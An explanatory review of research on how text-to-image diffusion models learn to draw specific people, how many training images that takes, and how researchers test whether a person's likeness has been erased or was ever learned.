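# Training data frequency and the erasure of specific people from generative models

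## How an image generator learns a person and what forgetting means

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many can draw particular people. Given a famous actor's name, they produce a picture of the actor's face, often in a setting where the actor was never photographed. If a model was trained on 50,000 pictures of one person and 50 of another, can its developers make it forget both equally well?

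Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives individuals a broad right to demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often interpret that right as covering models trained on the data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this interpretation is still disputed.

The model may also have nothing to forget about someone with only 50 pictures in the training data. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model needs a few hundred training images of a person's face before it starts to produce a recognisable likeness, a number called the imitation threshold.

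### How a name gets attached to a face

Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose weights and training data anyone can inspect. Its early versions were trained on about 2.3 billion pictures from the web, each with an English caption.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which is essentially a noise remover, as *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) explains. During training, a program takes a clean picture and adds random noise at a randomly chosen level. The network receives the noisy picture and predicts the noise. The program compares the prediction with the noise it added and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image remains.

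Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this procedure from pixels to a smaller, compressed version of the image and gave the network the caption as an extra input. Training then minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed image after $t$ steps' worth of noise, $\epsilon$ is the noise the program added, $y$ is the caption, $\tau(y)$ is the caption in numerical form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction.

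The formula doesn't refer to identity, so a name matters only because it helps the network guess. A heavily noised portrait could show almost anyone. A caption that names the sitter narrows the options, so a network that has linked the name to a certain jaw and hairline makes smaller errors. Every captioned picture of that person adjusts the weights slightly to strengthen this link. These adjustments happen constantly for a person with 50,000 pictures in the training data, but hardly ever for someone with 50 among billions of other images.

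A separate network called a text encoder splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 use the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors for a celebrity's name may therefore contain some information about the celebrity's looks before the image generator is trained.

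The token vectors reach the picture through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from positions in the half-finished image, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text tokens; $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each position compares its query with the key of every token. The softmax turns those comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. A patch becoming a face can therefore draw heavily on the tokens of a name. Summarising earlier work, *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) attributes the meaning of the prompt mainly to these layers and the spatial layout mainly to self-attention, in which parts of the image attend to one another.

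One more ingredient strengthens the effect of a name. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blanked out the conditioning information (in their experiments a class label, in a text-to-image model the caption) for a random share of the training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation time they combined the two predictions:

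$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

The first term uses the condition $c$ and the second does not. Raising $w$ exaggerates the difference $c$ makes, but also makes the pictures less varied. If the model has learned a face for a name, guidance makes that face more distinct; otherwise, it can only exaggerate other traits the model associates with the name, such as sex or ethnicity.

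The link between a name and a face can lie in the text encoder, in the cross-attention weights that translate the name into visual features, or in the rest of the network, which renders those features. It probably lies in several of these at once. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that semantic attributes are stored in a few components of the text encoder but spread widely across the U-Net, the denoising network in older versions of Stable Diffusion.

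Older generators give every cross-attention layer the same fixed encoding of the prompt, whereas the joint attention in more recent ones updates the text and image representations together as they pass through the network (*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, 2025). In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), Zarei, Basu and colleagues looked for where three newer generators use names. They measured how strongly a name's tokens influenced the image in each block, picked the most influential blocks, and generated the image again with a generic placeholder replacing the name in the prompt those blocks received. In FLUX, this removed celebrities much more readily than animals, which suggests that the model reads a celebrity's name in comparatively few places. In SANA, knowledge of all kinds was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks, while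 in PixArt-α it was more spread out. The experiment shows which blocks use the name to shape the image, but it is weaker evidence about where the model stores the face, because a block that never receives the name can't use it to retrieve a face stored elsewhere.

### A copy, a likeness or a stranger

When a name produces a face, one of three quite different things may have happened, and discussions of privacy often run them together.

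The model may have copied a photograph. Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz and got back, almost exactly, a training image whose caption contained her name. The two images differed by 0.031 on a pixel-difference scale from 0 to 1. To find such cases, they generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, because a model is far more likely to copy an image that is repeated in its training data. They recovered more than a hundred near-copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen combined.

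A model can also produce a recognisable likeness of a person without copying a training image. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable picture, but even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. Nasr and colleagues did not count it as memorised, but noted that the ability to make new, recognisable pictures of someone could still harm that person's privacy. Verma and colleagues call this ability imitation, and they worded their prompts differently from the training captions to keep copies out of their measurements. If a person's only publicity photo appears on hundreds of websites, a model could in principle copy the photo easily but draw the person poorly in a new scene.

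A generator may also respond to a name with a face that belongs to nobody. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared real names with similar-looking invented ones, such as "Jodie Foster" and "Jolie Fuster". Generators still drew a plausible face for the invented names, apparently guessed from the demographic associations of the name. *NAMESAKES* calls this identity fabrication. One model can also make up a face for a real person whom another model draws recognizably. Versions of Stable Diffusion XL drew the actress Casey Wilson fairly faithfully, while FLUX models drew generic women who did not resemble her.

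An image generator produces a made-up person when prompted with a name it never learned. One would expect the same result after a successful erasure, which complicates any test of forgetting.

### What would count as forgetting

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. *Name-level forgetting*, the weakest version, requires only that a prompt with the person's name no longer yields the person's face. *Prompt-level forgetting* requires that no prompt yields it, including aliases (other names, spellings, titles or descriptions that lead to the same person) and near-gibberish strings that an attacker finds by automated search. *Retraining-level forgetting* requires the edited model to behave like one trained on $D$ without $D_{\text{forget}}$, where $D$ is the training data and $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the part to forget. This is the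 formal definition in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026).

Name-level forgetting is easy to achieve and easy to mistake for something deeper. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes destruction, which removes a model's knowledge of a concept, from avoidance, which steers generation away from the concept but leaves the knowledge intact. Edited models often answer the forbidden prompt with a coherent but unrelated picture. Because models also answer random strings of letters with coherent pictures, people usually infer that the forbidden word now means as little to the model as a random string, but avoidance could also produce this result. In the paper's tests, which used objects and art styles rather than people, several edited models produced the erased concept again once the researchers searched for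 other inputs.

Prompt-level forgetting has its own difficulty, which is that nobody can try every prompt. A test can refute it but never establish it.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes the influence of particular data out of a model's parameters, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. Forgetting that matches retraining without the data achieves removal but does not guarantee suppression, so it is not quite the strongest form of forgetting. They argue that even if a developer deleted every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and trained again, the new model might still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because generative models generalise beyond their data. The same should hold for people. Given a long enough description of someone's face, a model trained without any photographs of them might still produce a close likeness.

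Researchers still treat retraining without a person's data as the reference standard, because data that a model never trained on cannot have shaped its weights. Anyone editing a finished model has to find an influence that nobody can read directly off the parameters. But retraining is expensive. Verma and colleagues estimated that finding one person's imitation threshold properly, by training a series of models with different numbers of that person's pictures, would cost about 10 million dollars for someone with 100,000 images. If each run halves the range that remains, that means about 17 runs at roughly 600,000 dollars each. Even a single run is a lot to spend on one person's request, and thousands of people might make one. A company could batch the requests, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly.

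Retraining also requires finding the person's pictures. When Verma and colleagues ran face recognition over 100,000 random images from Stable Diffusion's training data, they matched 34 faces to Kate Middleton, but only one of those images had her name in its caption. Some matches may be mistakes, but a developer who searched captions for a name would probably miss some of the pictures to delete.

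The person with 50 pictures looks like an odd case under all of these definitions. If the unedited model already generates a stranger when prompted with the name, it passes the name-level test before any erasure, and its pictures should differ little from those of a retrained model. A perfect erasure score for such a person is therefore not evidence that the erasure method works.

### Deciding whose face it is

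Researchers almost never have a retrained model for comparison, so they mostly edit the finished model and judge its pictures, which makes the choice of judge important.

One kind of judge is a face-recognition network that turns each face into a vector, its embedding. Face similarity is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which reaches 1 when they point the same way. Alper and colleagues average it over $k$ generated pictures:

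$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i \cdot e_{\text{ref}}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th generated face and $e_{\text{ref}}$ that of a real photograph, all scaled to length one.

Verma and colleagues compared verified photographs of celebrities with each other. Similarity never fell below 0.56 for the same person or rose above 0.36 for different people, so they set the cut-off for a match halfway, at 0.46. Generated faces score lower than photographs. In Stable Diffusion 1.1, even the best-imitated celebrities reached only about 0.5, and the versions of Casey Wilson that Alper and colleagues judged more faithful scored as low as 0.37. Researchers who applied the photographic cut-off to generated pictures could therefore conclude that a model had forgotten a person who was still recognisable.

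The choice of reference photograph also matters. Training images of Samuel L. Jackson show him at different ages, with and without hair and a beard, but the generator drew him only as bald and middle-aged. Verma and colleagues therefore compared each person's generated faces with the ten training images that most resembled them.

Human ratings agree with these scores to varying degrees. In a study by Verma and colleagues, 15 people rated generated images of celebrities, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.85. Alper and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.56 using 100 celebrities chosen for demographic balance. The correlation was 0.74 for White faces but 0.36 for Asian faces, and 0.65 for men but 0.47 for women. For some groups, a low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a model no longer produces a person's likeness.

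Erasure studies often evaluate images with a different tool, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector. GIPHY (2019), which runs a search engine for animated images, built it to label its own library. The detector finds the faces in an image and assigns each a name from a list of more than 2,300, which GIPHY drew from its 50,000 most popular searches. It scored 96.8 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set. On GIPHY's own celebrities, it reached 98 percent precision while covering 75 percent of the set.

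The detector's list of people limits its use in studying frequency. It has no label for private individuals, so it cannot identify them in a model's output. GIPHY had noisier training pictures for the less famous people on the list and had to clean them up, so the detector may be less reliable for them. *MACE* (2024), an erasure study whose benchmark others have adopted, narrows the selection further to 200 celebrities whose portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.4 the detector recognises more than 99 percent of the time. This is a sensible way to ensure there is a likeness to erase, but it excludes almost everyone the model draws badly.

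Damage to the generator can also pass for erasure, because a picture counts as a success if the detector finds no face in it. Farashah and colleagues checked for faces in 250 pictures per setting after erasing one, five or ten celebrities. With ESD, an early erasure method that fine-tunes the generator, only 66.0 to 73.6 percent of the pictures contained a detectable face, so at least a quarter of its apparent successes were pictures without one. With two other methods, UCE and GLoCE, more than 98 percent of the pictures contained a detectable face. A model that had never trained on the person would presumably still produce a face when asked for their portrait, so a missing face is more a sign of damage than of forgetting.

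Embedding scores leave pictures without a face out of the average, because there is no face to embed, instead of counting them as successes. *PECKER* (2026) applies the same rule to the detector's celebrity score, computing it only on pictures that contain a face, and reports the share without faces separately. Readers need both numbers, since a model that has almost stopped drawing faces could still score well on the few that remain.

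## How many training images a model needs before it can draw someone

The estimate that a model needs a few hundred pictures of a face comes from the study *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version from 2024 gives different thresholds for the same models, and the thresholds in both versions depend heavily on how the researchers counted pictures.

### Comparing people instead of models

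One person's exact threshold is the smallest image count at which a model retrained with that many of their pictures draws them recognisably:

$$T_j = \min\{k : I_j(M^j_k(p_j)) = 1\}$$

Here $M^j_k$ is a model whose training data contain exactly $k$ images of person $j$, $p_j$ is a prompt containing the person's name, and $I_j$ is 1 if a face detector recognises the person in the output and 0 otherwise.

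Retraining a model at many different image counts costs too much, so Verma and colleagues compared different people within existing models. A model trained on 50 pictures of one actor and 5,000 of another gives evidence about both counts.

The researchers assembled one set of 400 celebrities and another of 400 politicians, each covering a wide range of frequencies in the training data. For each person, they searched the training captions for the name and tried to download up to 100,000 of the matching pictures. Some pictures don't show the person named in the caption, as with some whose captions mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother. The researchers therefore collected up to ten reference photographs of each person from a search engine, checked them by hand, and kept only the training pictures with a face that matched one of them. The hand-checking was necessary because the automatic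 search for Miguel Bezos, for example, had picked out photographs of Jeff Bezos. Across the whole study, which also covered artists' styles, only about 60 percent of the pictures with a name in the caption showed what the name referred to.

The researchers then gave the model five prompts per person, such as "Close-up headshot of X", and generated 200 portraits from each, or 1,000 per person. They scored each person by the average face similarity between these portraits and the closest training pictures. The choice of prompt hardly affected the score.

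Finally they lined people up by image count and ran a standard change-detection algorithm, PELT, along the row of scores. If there is only one break to find, an algorithm of this kind does roughly the following. It tries every position in the row, replaces the scores on each side with their mean, and keeps the position $\tau$ that leaves the smallest squared error:

$$\min_{\tau}\left[\sum_{i \le \tau}(s_i - \bar{s}_{\text{left}})^2 + \sum_{i > \tau}(s_i - \bar{s}_{\text{right}})^2\right]$$

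The method adds another break only if doing so reduces the error by more than a fixed penalty. The image count at the first break is the reported imitation threshold.

### The measured thresholds

All the models in the study were trained on datasets from LAION, a nonprofit that compiles lists of image links and captions from the web. The oldest model, a latent diffusion model that was a forerunner of Stable Diffusion, appears only in the study's final version.

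| Model | Image-caption pairs | Celebrities, 2024 | Celebrities, 2025 | Politicians, 2024 | Politicians, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | – | 626 | – | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 399 | 234 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 371 | 234 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 527 | 617 | 369 | 385 |

The 2024 figures came without error bars. For the final version, the researchers drew random subsets of people 1,000 times, estimated the threshold each time and took the mean. They report 399 ± 3 in one place and 399 ± 85 in another. These are consistent if 85 is the standard deviation across the repeats and 3 is the standard error of their mean, since $85/\sqrt{1000} \approx 2.7$. The larger number is the useful one, because the smaller shrinks with more repeats, even without new people or pictures. With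 a spread of 85, there is little reason to treat 364 and 399 as different results.

These measurements cover old models, the newest from 2022. Verma and colleagues write that they can't know in advance how the threshold would change for larger models or datasets. For many newer generators, nobody outside the company that made them can count the training images, so researchers have to use a person's fame in place of a count.

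In the study, the number of images a model needs is fairly stable across datasets of very different sizes. For celebrities, it is 626 in a dataset of 400 million images and 617 in one of 5.85 billion, so the share falls about fifteenfold, from roughly one in 640,000 to one in 9.5 million. This suggests that adding billions of pictures of other things doesn't make a face much harder to learn, although the models also differ in other ways, including how long they trained.

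It is unclear why Stable Diffusion 2.1 needs more pictures than its predecessors. The researchers suspect the text encoder, because version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, while the earlier versions use OpenAI's original. As support, they note in the 2024 version of their paper that all five releases from 1.1 to 1.5 had thresholds of 234 or 252 pictures for politicians. But those releases also share their training data, which could also explain the similar thresholds.

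Human ratings broadly agree with the threshold. The researchers had raters score images of 40 celebrities, half below the threshold and half above, and counted a score of 3 or more out of 5 as a likeness. The result matched the person's side of the threshold for 33 of the 40 (82.5 percent). This is decent evidence that the model can draw a likeness of people well above the threshold but not of people well below it. It does little to confirm the exact number, because only seven of the 400 celebrities have image counts between 364 and 399, and a sample of 40 would probably include at most one of them.

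### Three assumptions and their exceptions

Comparing different people can replace retraining only if a model draws any two people about equally well when it has trained on the same number of pictures of each. Verma and colleagues tested this on pairs of people whose image counts differed by less than ten. The two people's scores differed by 0.0007 on average for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians.

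This is less reassuring than it looks, because the average could be close to zero even if the two people in each pair had very different scores. The same averages for artists' styles are negative, so the differences evidently can be positive or negative and cancel out. About fifty of the 400 celebrities also have fewer than ten pictures each. They form more than 1,200 pairs with one another, and nearly all of them score about zero anyway.

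The British actress Thandiwe Newton scored 0.26 with only 172 pictures under that name in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.1, well under the threshold. Celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Her count was low because it missed pictures labeled Thandie Newton, the spelling used in her credits for most of her career. The researchers found 12,177 of these, which brings her total to 12,349. Her score is therefore not evidence against treating people as interchangeable. Most of the other celebrities with low counts and high scores also went by a second name.

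Newton's case bears on another assumption, that only the image count affects the score. The text encoder gives her two names almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so pictures captioned with one spelling helped the model respond to the other. Pictures of one person might likewise affect how a model draws someone else with a nearly identical name. That can't happen every time, though, since generators drew generic faces for invented names close to those of real people, such as "Jolie Fuster".

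To rule out other influences, the researchers ran a small version of the experiment they couldn't afford to run in full. They chose ten politicians, among them Javier Milei and Vivek Ramaswamy, who had become prominent too late for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to be able to draw them. They mixed between 50 and 800 pictures of each with 10,000 random LAION images and trained the model further for one pass through the mixture. Average similarity reached 0.26 at 250 pictures, matching the average for politicians above the threshold in the unmodified model. The researchers had put that threshold at 234 pictures for this version, so they concluded that the two methods agree.

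I would be a mistake to lean on that agreement too hard.

The 250 pictures made up more than 2 percent of the new training data, but they would be only about one in nine million of the original 2.3 billion. The result still shows that image count matters when everything else stays the same, which comparing different people can't establish by itself.

The method also treats every picture of a person as equally useful. The researchers tested this by choosing 400 pictures of a politician at random, training on them, and repeating the process 20 times. For the five politicians they report, average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.38 and varied by only 0.02 or 0.03 between samples. But any random 400 pictures from the same pool will contain roughly the same mixture of portraits and crowd scenes, so the test shows that the choice of random sample matters little, not that a crowd scene is as useful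 for training as a portrait.

Models seem to learn less about a person's appearance from group photos than from solo ones. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six, and the model draws her poorly. Sofia Hellqvist is alone in 67 of 1,296 and Charli D'Amelio in 82 of 472, and both also score low. A plausible reason is that a caption attached to four faces doesn't identify which one is Cobb's.

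Group photographs explain about 20 percent of the cases in which a celebrity has a high image count but a low score, and the researchers found no common cause for the rest. Group photographs might also explain why politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities, since among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians have about twice as many solo pictures.

### Counting one person's pictures

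A caption count can differ from an image count in both directions. For someone who goes by several names, the count in the study's sense is

$$c = \sum_a N_a\,u_a\,v_a$$

where $N_a$ is the number of captions that contain name $a$, $u_a$ is the share of those image links that still work, and $v_a$ is the share of the downloaded pictures that show the person.

Suppose a hypothetical actress's name appears in 600 captions. Verma and colleagues could download 74 percent of their candidate pictures on average, and at that rate 444 of hers would remain. If 60 percent of those show her, her image count is 266, which is well below the threshold of 399 even though her caption count is well above it. If another 500 captions use her maiden name, they add $500 \times 0.74 \times 0.60 = 222$ pictures, which brings her total to 488 and puts her above the threshold again.

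The dead links also affect the threshold, because for people with fewer than 100,000 candidate pictures, the researchers counted only the matches they could still download. If the missing quarter was online when the models were trained, a measured threshold of 399 corresponds to about 540 training pictures.

The study's list of celebrities also contains several misspellings that its discussion of outliers doesn't mention. "Christiano Ronaldo", presumably the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, has 980 pictures, and "Jimmy Buffet", missing a final t, has 360. The list also includes "Lew Alcindor", the birth name of the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with 508 pictures. Each of these entries ranks a heavily photographed person too low. If the model still draws these people well, the entries lower the estimated threshold.

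All of these counts leave out pictures that show a person without naming them. Face recognition found Kate Middleton 34 times in a sample of 100,000 random images, which would imply about 780,000 pictures of her in the full dataset, while the study counted 220,536. Pictures that don't name her probably do little to help a model connect her name with her face.

### A step or a slope

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* that a model's ability to draw a subject improves with the number of training images more gradually than a threshold would suggest. Their paper is mostly about objects and scenes, but one experiment tests how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws public figures.

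They took 50,000 people from Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, and searched for their names in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION's data chosen for visual appeal. About 10,000 of the names appeared. From these they drew 360 people, adjusting the sample for frequency, and generated a picture of each with the prompt "headshot of" followed by the name. Six volunteers compared the pictures with reference photographs and scored each picture 1 if it was accurate, 0.5 if somewhat accurate, and 0 if inaccurate. Some pictures went to three volunteers to check that the scores were consistent.

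The average score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the caption count:

$$s(n) = a + b\log_{10} n$$

On this line, going from 50 captions to 500 improves the likeness as much as going from 5,000 to 50,000. Each further improvement of the same size takes ten times as much data. There is no count below which a person is safe from being drawn.

The two patterns have different consequences for deletion. Suppose a developer removes 1,000 pictures of someone and retrains the model. Under the logarithmic pattern, a person with 50,000 pictures should look almost the same, because $\log_{10} n$ falls by less than 0.01. For a person with 1,050 pictures it falls by 1.3, about 150 times as much. With a sharp threshold of 399 pictures, the person with 1,050 would become unrecognisable, while the likeness of the person with 50,000 would not change. Under either pattern, a famous person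 can remain recognisable if the developer misses a small share of their pictures. Removing 99 percent of 50,000 pictures leaves 500, which is still above the threshold.

Six raters and 360 pictures are a small basis for choosing between a slope and a step, and the counts are rough. Udandarao and colleagues counted captions without checking whether the pictures showed the person, and searched only the aesthetic subset, although the early versions of Stable Diffusion also learned from the larger dataset of 2.3 billion pairs. If some people's real counts are many times higher than the recorded ones, as Newton's was, the averages mix people from both sides of a sharp threshold, which can make a step look like a slope. Generous ratings could have a similar effect, since a stranger of the right age and sex might well be rated "somewhat" accurate.

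On the other hand, a change-detection algorithm that fits flat segments can find a break in a perfectly smooth slope. The best evidence on this comes from the experiment with the ten new politicians, because there Verma and colleagues controlled the counts themselves:

| Pictures of each politician | Average face similarity |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.29 |
| 800 | 0.34 |

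Every doubling of the image count adds between 0.05 and 0.09, with no unusual jump around 250, so the increase looks much more gradual than sudden. These are averages over ten politicians, though, so each one could still have a sharp threshold at a different count.

The slope can't continue forever, because at about 0.07 per doubling, someone with 50,000 pictures would reach roughly 0.74, and even the best-imitated celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1 score only about 0.5. The most likely shape is an S-curve, flat for people the model has hardly seen, rising over a wide middle range, and flat again for the very famous. The 2024 version of the threshold study gives slight support for this. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the algorithm found a second break at 8,571 pictures, far above the first at 364, so the likeness apparently keeps improving long after it becomes recognisable. A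 threshold of a few hundred is therefore best read as a rough marker of where the rise becomes noticeable across a group of people, not as a guarantee that the model can draw a particular person with 300 pictures.

### Most people are in the tail

Few people have enough pictures to reach the steep part of this curve. Four out of five people in the Wikidata sample had no captions in the aesthetic subset, even though all of them were notable enough to have a Wikidata entry. Udandarao and colleagues found the same imbalance among ordinary concepts, over two-thirds of which were almost absent from the datasets they examined. Concept frequencies also correlated strongly between datasets, so a concept that is rare in one web dataset is likely to be rare in another.

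Picture counts for the celebrities in the threshold study are similarly uneven, even though the researchers chose the celebrities to cover a wide range. Of the 400, 28 have no pictures in the data for Stable Diffusion 1.1, and about 145 have fewer than 399. All 400 together have only around 2 million pictures, and more than a quarter of those are of Donald Trump, who has 362,388, or Kate Middleton. In the researchers' random sample, 57 percent of images contained a face, which would mean about 1.3 billion such images in the full dataset. Most of the people in them are presumably unknown to the public.

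CommonPool, a newer dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web, overlaps substantially with LAION's largest collection. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited it in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* and estimate that at least 136,000 of its images show people's résumés. They also found credit card and passport numbers. Someone whose résumé is in the dataset may have their name, address and photograph there but far too few pictures for a model to learn their face.

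In CommonPool, face blurring also makes the number of captions that name a person differ from the number of pictures that clearly show their face. The dataset's download script blurs every face it detects unless the user turns blurring off. In the curators' tests, the detector found about 90.5 percent of faces, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces. If a person is named in 5,000 captions, 60 percent of the pictures show them, and the detector misses 9.5 percent of the faces, only about 285 pictures show their face clearly. That person would fall below the old threshold for celebrities, despite having as many captions as a famous person. Blurred pictures still show hair, build and clothing, and models trained on them could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance.

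## Testing whether a model knows a person when its training data is closed

Counting a person's pictures requires access to the training data, and most companies that make image generators keep theirs private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The company that makes the image generator Midjourney disclosed nothing about how it acquired its data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*.

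Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the data behind each new general-purpose model. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries give the amount of data only "within broad ranges". Black Forest Labs' summary for FLUX 3, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), ticks the box for more than a billion images and names none of the company's private datasets. "More than a billion" would be correct whether the data contained 50,000 pictures of someone or none. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 published summaries and estimated that another 20 were missing.

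Researchers who can't count how often a person appears in the training data can use the person's fame as a stand-in, or look for signs in the generated pictures that the model has learned the person's face. Alper and colleagues did both in NAMESAKES, their benchmark of real and invented names.

### Real names and invented ones

The benchmark starts from about 190,000 people with biographical fact boxes on English Wikipedia. Most of their pages get few views, so a random sample would contain hardly any famous people. To include more of them, the researchers grouped people by the logarithm of their page views and sampled evenly across the groups. After they dropped anyone without a freely licensed photograph of their face, 1,269 people remained, from Shakira, with roughly 100,000 views, to the businessman Remo Ruffini, with about ten.

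The researchers paired each person with an invented name. They replaced each part of the real name with the most similarly spelled name part on Wikipedia that began with the same letter, so Greg Abel became Gren Adel. None of the invented names belongs to any of the 190,000 people. They generated four pictures for every name with two versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL-Base and the faster SDXL-Turbo) and two of FLUX (Flux1-Dev and the faster Flux1-Schnell).

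Their test uses only these pictures, with no photograph of the person and no access to the model's weights. It has two measures. *Dispersion* is how much the faces generated for one name differ from each other:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}\rVert^2$$

Here $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the face embeddings of the $k$ pictures and $\bar{e}$ is their average. Since every embedding has length one, the formula simplifies to

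$$\delta = \frac{k-1}{k}(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the average face similarity between two of the pictures. With four pictures, dispersion is 0 if all the faces are identical and 0.75 if they have nothing in common. A model that knows a person should draw the same face every time, which gives a low value. If it doesn't know them, the face depends largely on the random noise it starts from, and dispersion should be high. Invented names averaged 0.58 in SDXL-Base, which corresponds to a similarity of only about 0.23 between pictures of the same supposed person.

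*Centroid similarity* compares a name's average face with the average faces of all the other names and keeps the closest match:

$$s_{\text{cen}} = \max_{\hat{e}' \in \mathcal{N}} \hat{e}\cdot\hat{e}'$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the name's average embedding, rescaled to length one, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of such averages for the other names. A known person should have a face that no other name produces, so centroid similarity should be low. Unknown names with similar demographic associations tend to produce similar faces, which makes it high. The measure is useful for models that produce little variety. If a generator draws the same stock face for every unfamiliar name, dispersion is misleadingly low, but centroid similarity is high.

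To check the measures, the researchers used them to predict each person's likeness score, the average face similarity between the generated pictures and a real photograph. They also trained a classifier to tell real names from invented ones. The table gives its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

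| Model | Variance in likeness explained by dispersion | Explained by both measures | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 55% | 58% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 29% | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 22% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 14% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Fame predicts likeness less well than the two measures together. Its correlation with the likeness score ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model, so it explained 13 to 28 percent of the variance, while the two measures together explained at least 33 percent. The test takes only a few seconds to a few minutes per name on a single graphics card.

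For the least famous tenth of the people, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to guessing. Alper and colleagues take this as a sign that the test works, since a model that has never learned a person should respond to their name as it does to an invented one. The model probably never learned most of these people. But the group has only about 127 names, and the AUC would hardly change if the model had slightly learned a few of them.

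An AUC above 0.5 doesn't prove memory either, because the researchers matched names by spelling without controlling for the ethnicity they suggest. For example, they changed Whitney Blake to Whitley Blaže, and a generator might draw a different sort of person for the new surname even if it had learned nothing about Blake. This could account for some of the separation in the less famous half.

### Why fame is a poor substitute for a count

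The best check on page views as a substitute for training data frequency comes from research on language models. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often people's names appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a language model whose training data is public. The counts and the page views had a rank correlation of 0.82.

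That correlation is high partly because the sample consisted of the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned of 5,000 people, with nobody in between. If page views separated the two groups perfectly and ordered people at random within each, the correlation would already be 0.75. Within the most mentioned group it was 0.557, and within the least mentioned group it was 0.003. Page views can therefore distinguish a famous person from a little-known one, but they are useless for telling which of two little-known people appears more often in the data.

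Results from other comparisons in text vary widely. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.335 between page views and how often 35,868 people, places and things appear in a sample of Wikipedia text. Page views were a better measure of models' familiarity with names. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), they had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the probability that 22 language models gave to a name.

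The number of photographs of a person may track fame less closely than the number of mentions does. A novelist can have millions of readers and few published pictures, while a minor actor may appear in thousands of agency photos. English Wikipedia page views can also understate fame, because an actor who is famous in Indonesia may have few English-speaking readers. Mozafari and colleagues counted page views only up to the end of 2024, when OLMo's training data stops, because someone can become famous later. The page views in NAMESAKES date from January 2026, well after the release of the generators it tests.

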